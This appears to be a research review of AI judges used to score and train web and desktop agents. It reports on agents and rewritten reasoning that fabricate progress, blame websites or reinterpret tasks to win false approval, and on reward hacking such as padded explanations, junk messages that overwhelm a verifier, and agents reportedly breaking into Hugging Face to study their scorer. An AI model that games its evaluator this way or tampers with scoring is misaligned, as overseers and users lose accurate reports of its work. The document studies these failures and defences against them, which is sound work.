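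Genuine evidence can still mislead if the agent chooses all of it. DeepSeek-R1 is instructed to assume that anything the evidence doesn't show did not happen. This is a sensible precaution against unproved claims of success, but it helps an agent that has done something the user didn't want. If an agent buys the right laptop but also adds a warranty, it could submit the screen showing the laptop and omit the one showing the warranty. A judge could reduce this risk by requiring certain evidence, such as the final order summary, or by searching the full trajectory for side effects, as the Universal Verifier does. Searching everything would lose some of the savings that selected evidence is meant to provide.

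## How often automatic judges are wrong, and in which direction

Model judges supply rewards, select demonstrations and score tests, so even agents trained without a reward often depend on them. Before training an agent on a judge's verdicts, researchers can compare them with human verdicts on the same attempts. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) did this with 931 human-labelled attempts by phone agents, and reports that the results of such a comparison predict how useful a judge will be for evaluating and training agents.

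### Twenty-seven judges on the same attempts

OSReward, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, compares 27 general-purpose models as judges. Its 1,019 attempts come from agents built on four model families, working on live websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. People judged 440 successful and 579 failed. Each judge received the request, the agent's reasoning and actions at every step, and the last five screenshots, and returned a verdict in a single call.

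Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%. The table shows five of the others, including the strictest and one of the most lenient.

| Judge | Accuracy, all | Failures accepted, all | Successes rejected, all | Failures accepted, hard | Successes rejected, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8% | 18.2% | 4.3% | 50.0% | 18.6% |
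| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 27.0% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0% | 45.1% | 0.9% | 97.5% | 2.3% |

Sun and colleagues describe 90% accuracy as a common working standard for a judge used in training, and the best models nearly meet it. But accuracy on a fairly balanced set is a poor measure of how reliable a weak agent's rewards are. If an agent succeeded in 20 of 100 attempts, GPT-5.5 would accept about 18 of the successes and 10 of the failures at these error rates, so about a third of the rewards would go to failures, compared with more than half if GPT-4o were the judge.

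People also find these attempts hard to judge. Before any discussion, two annotators agreed 83.3% of the time. If all annotators erred equally often and independently, each would have been right about 91% of the time, roughly as often as the best models. The final labels should be more accurate than a single annotator's, because senior reviewers settled the disagreements.

On the 284 hard attempts, the best judge was 69.7% accurate and the average judge 52%. A judge that rejected every attempt would also have scored 69.7%, because that share of the attempts failed, but it would be useless for training an agent. Sun and colleagues drew the hard set mostly from attempts on which their annotators had disagreed, and deliberately included more failures. The results therefore show where judges go wrong, but probably overstate how often they err in ordinary use.

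### Mostly lenient, with exceptions

Across all 27 judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, though for the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one. Two-thirds of all errors were acceptances of attempts in which the agent had stopped short of the goal, typically while claiming to have reached it. In one attempt that several judges wrongly accepted, the agent recommended a documentary as recently popular although the page showed that it dated from 2017.

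Automatic judges usually err by being too lenient, but a developer can't assume this of a particular model. Sun and colleagues write that every judge's leading error was accepting an incomplete task, yet by their own figures GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected about 119 successes and wrongly accepted only about 45 failures. The Universal Verifier usually runs on GPT-5.2 and rejects about a third of successes, so some of its strictness may come from the model and not from the verifier's design.

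Longer reasoning and majority voting helped little. Longer reasoning improved the weakest judge tested by 2.8 points and the strongest by 0.4. A majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by about one point, at several times the cost. The gain was small because the judges tended to fail on the same attempts. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of attempts, but a vote can't identify which one.

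Verdicts are also less stable than average accuracy suggests. When Sun and colleagues reran the same judge on the same attempt with some randomness in its output, 6% to 9% of verdicts changed. These changes largely cancel out in an agent's average score, but they matter more in training, where each verdict becomes the reward for a single attempt.

### Results for the web

On the hard set, the judges did best on mobile attempts and worst on Windows, with the web in between. Sun and colleagues also ran the judges on attempts from WebArena and compared their verdicts with its programmatic checks. The best judges came within about six points of 90% agreement. AgentRewardBench showed that those checks reject many attempts that experts consider successful, so the judges' true accuracy there was probably somewhat higher.

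The length of an attempt may matter more than the platform. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, the judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57% once attempts went past 16 steps, and the share of failures they accepted rose from 20% to 37%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the judges seeing only the last five screenshots, which can't confirm everything that happened in a long attempt. A web task with several requirements poses the same problem, since the agent may have set a required filter twenty steps earlier.

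### What the agent writes and what the screen shows

Sun and colleagues removed or changed one part of the judge's input at a time to find out what determines its verdict. Replacing the last five screenshots with three, or with the first and the last two, changed accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the written record of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and by several times that on web tasks. They conclude that judges rely far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, which would explain why they so often accept a confident claim of success.

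This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The judges became less accurate without the written record, but they may rely on it because it contains real evidence, such as what the agent typed into a search box. When Sun and colleagues removed only the reasoning and kept the actions, accuracy fell by just 1.8 points. Testing whether judges believe false statements would require changing only those statements.

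Researchers from the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois did this in *Gaming the Judge* (2026). They took 800 attempts at web tasks, 300 of them from AgentRewardBench, and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the agent's reasoning at each step. The actions and screenshots stayed the same, so a correct verdict on the original was also correct on the rewritten version. They used five kinds of rewriting:

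- competence boosting, which makes the agent sound confident and decisive;
- reflective reasoning, which makes it sound slow and careful;
- progress fabrication, which reports steps that never happened;
- environment blaming, which invents faults in the website to excuse the agent's behaviour;
- task reinterpretation, which subtly changes what the task was.

One task was to find a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, from 30 March to 2 April 2025. The agent clicked 31 March as the check-in date. Given the agent's original reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the wrong date and rejected the attempt. The rewritten reasoning described the same click as selecting 30 March and added that the system had confirmed the date. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted this version, although the record still listed the click on 31 March.

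Fabricated progress had the largest effect, adding 20 to 30 percentage points to the share of failures that GPT-4o and another judge, GLM-4.1V, accepted as successes. Competence boosting, which introduced no false claims, still added 5 to 10 points, while reflective reasoning had a relatively small effect. Blaming the website raised Claude Sonnet 4's acceptance rate for failures by 7.8 points, to one and a half times its previous level.

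In one example of task reinterpretation, an agent had looked for cruises through the Suez Canal and found none. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, initially faulted the agent for clicking on irrelevant links and never looking for a full list of cruises. After the agent's reasoning was rewritten to present the same browsing as a systematic search, the judge accepted the absence of results as a valid answer.

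### Warnings, rubrics and more computation

As a possible remedy, the researchers told the judges to base their verdicts on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. The table shows the share of failures that four of the nine judges accepted with the original reasoning, and how much fabricated progress raised that share with and without this warning.

| Judge | Failures accepted, original reasoning | Rise without warning | Rise with warning |
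|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.9% | 36 points | 32 points |

The warning helped most where the problem was already smallest. Judging against a list of key points, as WebJudge does, also helped some models, but less consistently. Taking the majority of 32 GPT-4o verdicts instead of 4 reduced the effect of fabricated progress by only about a tenth. OSReward's results also suggest that warnings have limited effect, because its instructions warned every judge that the agent's history might wrongly claim success.

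Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge would prevent this kind of deception, but it also made judges miss more real successes. For example, o4-mini's recall fell by about 13 points. Across the remedies, the judges that became hardest to fool also rejected the most real successes. The researchers conclude that the remedies mainly make judges stricter and do little to help them tell real progress from invented progress.

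*Gaming the Judge* relied on GPT-5 to label the 500 attempts that didn't come from AgentRewardBench, which weakens its measurements. GPT-5 matched one person's verdicts on all 50 tasks the researchers checked, but the precision and recall they report for other models imply that at most four of the 50 were successes. GPT-5's labels may also make GPT-5-mini look better than it is, since related models may share errors. The rise in false positives is more reliable than the starting rates, because the same labels apply before and after the rewriting.

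A model instructed to deceive is also a harsher test than an ordinary agent. A smaller experiment came closer to normal use. Two agents, both running on GPT-5-mini, attempted 50 web tasks. One was told to report problems plainly. The other was told to sound confident and play problems down, which a developer could ask for without meaning to deceive anyone. Their real success rates were almost the same. GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success by 19.6 and 22.9 points respectively.

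### When one judge trains the agent and another scores it

If a style of writing can persuade two unrelated judges, training an agent with one and testing it with the other may not show whether it has improved at the tasks. In OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to choose the demonstrations and supply the reward, and GPT-4o and o4-mini to score the tests. The agent might have become better at the tasks, at convincing judges, or both.

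A judge's ordinary errors don't inflate a gain. If an agent's real success rate is s, the rate that a judge measures is

measured rate = recall × s + false positive rate × (1 − s).

If a judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, an agent that really succeeds 40% of the time will have a measured success rate of 48%. If training raises real success to 60% and the judge's error rates stay the same, the measured rate will rise to 62%, a gain of 14 points when the real gain is 20. But if real success stays at 40% and the agent's failures become more convincing, so that the judge accepts 40% of them, the measured rate will still rise to 60%, almost as high as for the agent that improved.

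A test judge from another company offers less protection than one might expect, because judges from different companies seem to share many of their mistakes. In OSReward, agreement between judges was only slightly higher within a model family (a kappa of 0.73) than across families (0.71). Two judges with 89% accuracy and unrelated errors would have a kappa of only about 0.6. A second judge still helps detect some failures, such as the fall in test scores when Yang and colleagues trained with Qwen3-VL-8B as judge.

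Developers often defend an automatic judge by reporting how well it agrees with people. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark for personalised web agents, reports 97% agreement on task success over 100 cases. Three of the benchmark's developers labelled those cases, using the same rubric and inputs as the judge. This tests whether the judge applies the rubric correctly, but if the inputs leave out an unwanted purchase, both the people and the judge will miss it.

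Judging is also much easier when the right answer is known. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini compared agents' answers with stored correct ones and agreed with people in 48 of 50 cases. People had marked 43 of the 50 answers wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them 43 times. These figures don't measure how often the same model would be right about a live task with no stored answer.

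A judge that agrees with human labels before training may not agree with them afterwards, because training changes how the agent fails and the judge may not recognise the new failures. To rule out the possibility that the agent has only become better at convincing the judge, people would have to label attempts from both the original and the trained agent without knowing which agent made each one.

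### Results that don't depend on a model's verdict

Some agents were trained on a model's verdicts but were tested with programs that scored them, including those Qi and colleagues trained in WebRL and those Wan and colleagues trained on SeekJudge. These programs can be wrong too, but a confident account of the task can't change their results.

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a desktop agent by imitation. They used WebJudge to sort attempts at 20,000 tasks into successes and failures, and two other model judges to pick out individual correct steps. The agent learned from examples of both normal work and recovery from mistakes, and completed 47.4% of OSWorld's tasks. WebJudge had agreed with people 90% of the time in their check, so a judge with a noticeable error rate can still help select useful training data. However, the agent received no reward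 from the judge, so it had no opportunity to search for the kinds of mistakes the judge misses.

Human scoring of agents on live websites is rarer. Human annotators gave Fara-7B, an agent trained by imitation, a success rate on WebVoyager more than 11 points lower than model judges did. A gap that large could reverse the ranking of two agents if people scored one and a model scored the other. OpenWebRL and WebGym, which provide the main evidence for reinforcement learning on live websites, still use model judges for their test scores, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

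### Newer models and better-built judges

OSReward gives considerable support to the argument that these error rates describe judges developers should no longer use. GPT-4o accepted 31% of the failures, while GPT-5.5 accepted 12%. On the hard set, they accepted 83% and 32%, respectively. But some of the results that people now cite depend on GPT-4o, which supplied the reward for Kar and colleagues and scored two of OpenWebRL's three test sets.

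The evidence about deception comes from older models than the evidence about ordinary errors. All nine judges in *Gaming the Judge* date from 2024 or 2025, while the strongest models in OSReward date from April and May 2026. Later models may resist false claims even better than o4-mini, which resisted them much better than GPT-4o did. Good results on ordinary attempts wouldn't establish this, because the nine judges had similar F1 scores on the original reasoning but differed widely in how easily the rewritten reasoning fooled them.

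Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier and its rivals on the same model and found that better design alone can reduce false positives. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, measured how much inspecting the environment improves a judge. Their verifier breaks the request into requirements and looks for evidence on each one. Its software labels the agent's closing message as a claim and never marks a requirement as met on a claim alone. This is a firmer safeguard than a written warning, which the model can ignore.

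All the judges in the following comparison ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and each benchmark's official checker supplied the correct verdicts.

| Judge | Failures accepted, OSWorld | Successes rejected, OSWorld | Failures accepted, AndroidWorld | Successes rejected, AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judging in one call | 27.9% | 25.0% | 15.4% | 30.3% |
| Program written by a model | 25.9% | 21.9% | 16.9% | 15.2% |
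| VeriCUA | 13.9% | 28.7% | 7.7% | 12.1% |

VeriCUA halved the false positive rate on both benchmarks, partly because it gave no verdict on 22% of the OSWorld attempts and 18% of the AndroidWorld ones, which the table counts as rejections. Its verdicts were correct 88.7% of the time on OSWorld and 95.1% on AndroidWorld.

Both of these benchmarks let the judge read files and databases on the machine that the agent used, which a live website usually wouldn't allow. Sun, Yu and colleagues also tested VeriCUA on recordings, including attempts from WebArena and OSReward, and report that it agreed with the reference labels better than the other judges did, especially on hard cases. If a recording doesn't settle whether a requirement was met, VeriCUA uses the verdict of a model that has read the attempt once.

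## What happens when an agent is trained against an imperfect judge

Researchers usually measure a judge's error rates on attempts by agents that never trained against it. Training makes whatever the judge accepts more common, including failures it wrongly accepts, so a mistake that affects a few attempts at the start may affect most of them by the end.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. They compare the true reward with the proxy used in training. The two are hackable if an agent could behave in two ways, A and B, such that

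proxy(A) < proxy(B) and true(A) > true(B),

where each value is the average reward for that behaviour. An agent that moves from A to B earns more reward and gets worse at the task. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner prefers the latter. Counting the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable.

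Agents trained by reinforcement learning choose their actions partly at random, which makes unhackable proxies much rarer. In an invented example, the best flight is worth 3 to a user, an acceptable flight 2 and no booking 0. The judge gives 1 for either flight and 0 for no booking, so it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. One agent books the best flight 80% of the time and otherwise books nothing, while another always books an acceptable flight. The first agent is worth more to the user on average (2.4 against 2.0), but training would favour the second because its average score from the judge is higher (1.0 against 0.8).

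Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the agent can mix its behaviours in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every behaviour. But if the agent chooses from a finite set of behaviours, a useful unhackable proxy exists under a mild condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this second theorem of theirs in corrected form.

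Practically every judge of web tasks is hackable by this definition, so it can't help a developer choose between them. Being hackable in this sense means only that training could make the agent worse, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) gives a less strict definition. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward for some reference agent. The proxy is hackable if the agent that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference agent. For a web agent, the natural reference is the agent before reinforcement learning. This comparison is easier to make in practice, but it would miss a run in which the agent improved slightly while mostly learning to satisfy the judge.

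### Correct acceptances and hacks

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study how such a run develops. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward. They divide accepted attempts into correct ones and hacks, where a hack is any accepted failure, whether or not the agent was trying to deceive anyone. If the judge accepts a share p of all attempts, and a share q of those are hacks, then

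correct attempts = p × (1 − q).

The reward depends only on p. Correctness falls while the reward rises whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

Training lowers the share of correct attempts when hacks replace correct ones among those accepted, and raises it when the judge accepts more attempts overall. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of attempts and a quarter of those are hacks, so 30% of all attempts are correct. Training then raises acceptance to 60%. If a quarter of accepted attempts are still hacks, 45% of all attempts are correct. If the hacked share has risen to 55%, only 27% are correct, even though the reward has gone up by half.

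Moya and colleagues identify two influences on the hacked share, meaning the fraction of accepted attempts that are hacks. First, hacks affect training in proportion to this share, so a larger share tends to grow faster. Second, learning to succeed can make hacks more common. For example, a web agent that learns to finish with a clear, complete report may get more of its successes accepted, but its failures will look more complete too. Learning to succeed can also reduce the hacked share.

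In a simple simulation, the effect of training depended on how common hacks were at the start. When hacks made up 10% of accepted attempts, reward and correctness both rose. At 50%, correctness fell throughout training. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, so early improvement on real tasks doesn't guarantee that further training will help.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows how completely a hack can replace the intended behaviour. It doesn't show how often this would happen on websites,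 because the researchers had planted the shortcut and taught the model to use it before these rounds.

A developer can't detect reward hacking from the judge's verdicts alone. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a world in which every accepted attempt is correct with one in which some are hacks. The judge gives the same verdicts in both, so training produces the same attempts, rewards and updates. A program that analyses only a record of these can't distinguish the two worlds, however detailed the record is. A person who reads the attempts may still notice a hack, because they know things about the task that the verdicts don't contain.

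The theory assumes that the judge accepts every correct attempt, but the judges used for web agents reject some correct ones. This means the share of rejected attempts that are correct can also change.

### One false acceptance in a group of eight

OpenWebRL's training method, a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), values each attempt by how far its reward lies from the group's average, in standard deviations. If an agent fails a task eight times and the judge accepts one of the failures, that attempt gets a value of about +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight with yes-or-no rewards. Each of the others gets about −0.38. With correct verdicts, all eight rewards would have been 0 and the trainer would have discarded the group. If one of the other attempts had succeeded and also been accepted, the success and the accepted failure would each have got +1.73.

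Rosset and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 22% for WebJudge on o4-mini and 1% for their Universal Verifier. If errors are independent, WebJudge would accept at least one attempt in 86% of groups of eight failed attempts, and the Universal Verifier would do so in 8%. For groups of five failed attempts, the group size OpenWebRL uses, the figures would be 71% and 5%.

On a task that the agent never completes, a group's rewards differ only if the judge wrongly marks some attempts as successes. Discarding groups with identical rewards therefore removes every group the judge scored correctly, and in each remaining group, the agent is rewarded for at least one failed attempt. Yang and colleagues keep collecting attempts until they have 48 groups with differing rewards, so these groups also take places that correctly scored groups from other tasks could have filled.

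In a hypothetical example, half of the tasks are too hard for the agent, and it completes each of the others on half of its attempts. The judge accepts every real success. Training uses groups of eight attempts at the same task and discards any group whose attempts all get the same verdict. If the judge also accepts 22% of failures, 47% of the remaining groups come from tasks the agent never completes. If it accepts 1% of failures, that share falls to 7%.

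These figures are calculated, not measured, and real errors are correlated. A judge that accepts one failure because of its confident closing message will probably accept others that end the same way. At the same average error rate, correlated errors may affect fewer groups, but they reward a feature that the agent can learn to reproduce. Random errors reward different behaviour each time, so their effects partly cancel out.

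In a robot-arm experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model given a generic instruction judged whether the arm had finished assembling a nut. The model often gave the reward too early. The agent collected more and more reward during training but never completed the task.

### Agents that learned to satisfy the judge

Yang and colleagues found something similar on live websites when they used the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. Their agent earned more reward in training than the agents trained with GPT-4.1 or the distilled judge but had a much lower success rate on Online-Mind2Web, which they call clear reward hacking.

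However, GPT-4.1 also judged success in this comparison, which favoured the other two agents because they had trained on verdicts from GPT-4.1 or its student. If either agent had learned to exploit GPT-4.1's mistakes, the comparison wouldn't show it. Both agents also improved by about 20 points on the benchmark's official scores, which is some reassurance because those scores came from o4-mini.

Training an agent too many times on the same attempts can also lower its success rate while its reward stays high. When Yang and colleagues updated the agent three times on each batch instead of twice, the reward stayed high, but the success rate peaked early and later declined. They attribute this partly to reusing old attempts, so the judge's errors may not be the main cause.

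Some hacking occurs while the agent is still improving. In Wan and colleagues' desktop experiment, the agent trained with CUAJudge became slightly better at the tasks, but the rules confirmed only about one-sixth of its apparent progress. A developer who checked only that real success had not fallen would have missed the hacking.

The exploit reported in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is easier to recognise. Gaia2 tests agents on a simulated phone with apps for messages, shopping and other everyday uses. Its verifier takes each action that changes something and compares it with a reference action. Details such as email identifiers must match exactly, while a language model judges free text.

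On search tasks, the only such action is the message that gives the user the answer. When Froger and colleagues used the verifier as a reward, the agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex strings that looked like code. One accepted message had no meaningful content but had overwhelmed the language model judging it. They added the same check on message style to every task, and report that this prevented hacking in later experiments.

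The current verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were successes, compared with 53% for a language model judging in a single call. But the 450 attempts came from running various models on the benchmark, and Froger and colleagues don't describe any of those models as trained against the verifier. We therefore can't predict from these figures how accurate the verifier would be with an agent that has had thousands of chances to find its weaknesses.

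An agent may also interfere with the scoring process, which Skalse and colleagues treat as a special case of reward hacking called reward tampering. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July seemed to have done so mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

### An experiment with a known true score

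*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which researchers can compute an exact measure of success to compare with the judge's verdicts, which is not possible on live websites. A policy program decides whether to allow or block an action, such as an agent's use of a tool, and a language model must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so software can work out exactly which features mattered. The true score falls if the model omits a relevant feature or cites an irrelevant one.

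The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this exact score and against several flawed verifiers, while recording the exact score of every explanation. Before training, the model had a true score of 0.731. The table shows one run for each verifier.

| Verifier used in training | Reward it reported at the end | True score on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.932 | 0.838 |
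| Are the cited features enough to determine the decision? | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Are the necessary features among those cited? | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Is the stated decision right? | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Exact score, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.515 | 0.678 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 1.000 | 0.865 |

The verifiers in the second and third rows do not penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to cite more of them. In one explanation from late in training, it cited eight features when only three had determined the decision. On new cases, the verifier in the second row gave these padded explanations a score of 0.940, although the true score had fallen to 0.667.

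With the verifier that checked only the decision, rewards within a group were usually identical because nearly every explanation stated the right decision. The model therefore learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Random misreading lowered the true score but gave the model no particular flaw to exploit.

Training against the language model judge did no measurable harm, although the judge gave the same perfect reward as the verifiers that the trained model had exploited. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected hacking because the judge's scores were too generous at the start of training. But when they tested it on pairs of explanations of known quality, it ranked the worse one higher only 9% of the time. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so a judge that ranks them correctly can be useful even if all its scores are too high.

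Arunkumar and colleagues use this ranking error to predict how much harm a verifier will do. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the agent, verifiers that scored explanations too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low. In a replication with different software, the ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the difference is better supported than its size. The damage from the padded explanations was 0.218 in the original runs but between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten replications.

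A judge that seems safe with a weak agent may fail with a stronger one. When a version of another model, Phi-3.5-mini, was trained on the verifier that rewarded padding, its score fell by only 0.017. After more preparatory training raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, the drop was 0.087. These experiments used short explanations and small models, and Arunkumar and colleagues ran the language-model judge only once, so its good result may not carry over to long attempts on the web.

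### Changing the judge during training

A developer can retrain the judge on the agent's latest attempts so it learns to recognise new kinds of failure. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 by having people compare new clips as the robot trained. Yang and colleagues trained their distilled judge on attempts from online training, which may help explain why it worked better than the untrained judge of the same size.

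But retraining needs labels from a better source than the judge's existing standard. For example, training the distilled judge on more of GPT-4.1's verdicts can't teach it to reject a failure that GPT-4.1 also accepts. Gaia2's developers could repair their verifier because they noticed the strange messages, but they might have missed an exploit that looked like an ordinary answer.

Stricter acceptance is easier to introduce, and Arunkumar and colleagues recommend it when a developer must choose between the two kinds of error. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the pass rate under the judge OS-Themis was 16.9 points lower than under the rules at the start of training and 13.9 points lower at the end. Its strictness largely prevented reward hacking, but success as measured by the rules rose by only about 5 points, much the same as under the lenient CUAJudge.

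A strict judge can also leave a weak agent with too little to learn from. If an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts, about 34% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. If the judge rejects a third of successes, only about 24% of groups contain one it accepts. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on mathematics problems in which random wrong rejections did more harm than random wrong acceptances. The two findings are compatible if leniency is most dangerous when the agent can reproduce the failures that the judge accepts. A developer would then do better to be strict about those failures than to raise the threshold for every attempt.

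If the judge can't see the agent's reasoning, the agent can't earn reward by describing its work favourably, but the judge also misses more real successes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to predict how an environment will respond to an agent, calls a related problem "reward hacking through self-praise". The paper uses tags to separate the prediction from the rest of the model's output, and bases part of the reward on a rule-based check, which a judge's biases can't affect.

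Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge leaves other ways to influence it. In OpenWebRL, the judge reads only the agent's actions and final answer, yet the agent trained with Qwen3-VL-8B still learned to satisfy the judge without completing the tasks. Gaia2's agent exploited the message to the user, which the judge has to read because it contains the answer. Hiding the reasoning may still help people monitor the agent. If the reasoning affects the reward, the agent may learn to write reasoning that the judge scores highly, which would make it a less reliable guide to what the agent is doing.

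Developers can also limit how far training moves the agent from its starting behaviour. Yang and colleagues limit the size of each update but leave out a common penalty for moving away from the original model. Such limits make the agent slower to learn correct behaviour as well as hacks, and Moya and colleagues prove that these limits can't guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct attempts. Stopping training early would avoid a later decline, but the developer would need a trustworthy measure of success to know when to stop.

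### Checking the judge against other evidence

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, recommends fixed checks that can overrule a model judge. The advice comes from several months of running systems that rewrote prompts automatically. These systems did not train the model, but like training, they searched for whatever earned a higher score.

In one case, an optimiser was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human reviewers. It replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning ratings. The surrounding software filled in a default of 3 out of 5, which happened to reduce the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the version without a rubric as the best. Checking that the judge had returned a rating would have prevented this.

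OpenWebRL already has a few checks of this kind, since an attempt that never finishes gets no reward regardless of the judge's verdict. On live websites, code can rarely confirm that the whole task was completed. A developer could include some tasks on copied sites, where programs can check success, and compare the programs' results with the judge's verdicts during training, as Wan and colleagues did on desktop tasks. If the judge's pass rate rose faster than the programs' pass rate on those tasks, the agent would probably be exploiting the judge on live sites too. This comparison would miss exploits that work only on live sites.

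Wahi also plants canary cases, which are tasks that no honest agent can pass. For a web agent, a canary could be a request to book a flight on a date when the airline doesn't fly. If the judge accepts a claimed booking, the developer knows the verdict is wrong without anyone labeling the attempt. The share of canaries the judge accepts would show whether false acceptances are increasing, but it might understate the problem, because a judge may easily spot an impossible booking but miss an unmet requirement in an otherwise sensible one.

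Held-out tasks are a weaker safeguard if the same judge scores them, because a way of reporting failure that persuades the judge can also work on new tasks. Arunkumar and colleagues saw a similar effect with the model that had learned to pad its explanations. When they tested it on real policies from outside its training, it still cited nearly every feature, yet it had the highest overall score of the models compared, because padding lowered scores less on the real cases.

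Human reviewers can detect such a problem from a small sample if the change is large. If they check 100 accepted attempts at each stage and the hacked share rises from 10% to 30%, the increase is much larger than the sampling error of about 3 to 5 points. The sample has to come from the agent's current attempts, since its failures change during training. If developers repeatedly use the same labelled set to choose between training runs, they may select an agent that benefits from mistakes in those labels.

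Correcting the agent takes more labels than detecting the problem. Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers in their digit task and used the results to make the hacks less likely, adjusting the correction so that overall acceptance kept rising. The final answers were correct 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted answer, 95.2% when they audited a quarter, and 2.2% when they audited none. But the audits were always right, and the model had one obvious shortcut, so a sample could expose most of the problem. A web agent can fail in many ways, and human reviewers disagree about success, so auditing a quarter of its accepted attempts would probably remove fewer hacks.

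## Whose standard decides that a task succeeded

People can audit an agent's accepted attempts only if they know what should count as success. On an open-ended web task, several parties have a claim to decide this: the user who made the request, the people who write and label the tasks, the developer responsible for the agent, and the owner of the website it acts on. They usually agree, but when they don't, a judge that is accurate by one party's standard can be wrong by another's.

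### The user, real or imagined

The user has the most obvious claim to decide whether a task such as booking a flight succeeded, because the ticket is in their name and they paid for it. They also know what they left out of the request. In *τ-bench*, for example, a traveller mentions only after seeing the flights that they won't leave before 11 a.m. But users can misjudge a result too. Someone may be content with a $240 ticket until they learn that the next page listed a $190 seat.

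In training there is usually no real user. Models or annotators wrote the requests and nobody will use the results, so somebody has to imagine what a user would accept. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user, looking at the end state, would consider the task done. They acknowledge that real users differ. For example, if someone asks where NeurIPS 2025 is taking place, it is debatable whether an answer can leave out the secondary venue in Mexico City.

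To reach consistent verdicts, they mainly assume that this user cares most about the primary purpose of the request. For example, someone who wants a restaurant table will accept a booking through OpenTable instead of Resy, unless they have said otherwise. They also assume that the user forgives small inaccuracies, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but not invented claims or an unrequested warranty.

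Rosset and colleagues present these as beliefs about users but don't support them with a survey. The assumption about the warranty seems safe, since few people want to pay for something they didn't ask for. The assumption about booking sites is weaker, because a user may have named Resy to spend a voucher there. The team's list of agent errors includes silently switching to another source, so the verdict on the OpenTable booking may depend on whether the agent tried Resy first and reported the change.

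The imagined user is also better informed than most real ones, because the Universal Verifier compares the agent's claims with the screenshots. One annotator described a task in which the agent named UPS pick-up points and listed services that sounded normal for UPS. The annotator first gave it credit, then saw that none of the services appeared in the screenshots and admitted to "filling in gaps with 'likely true' background knowledge". A real user would probably have been satisfied, and would have lost nothing if the services existed.

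In another task, the agent had to find weekly house cleaning. It selected a weekly filter on one site but recommended a cleaner from another source, where nothing confirmed that the cleaner offered weekly visits. Here the strict verdict protects the user, who would otherwise discover the problem only after calling the cleaner.

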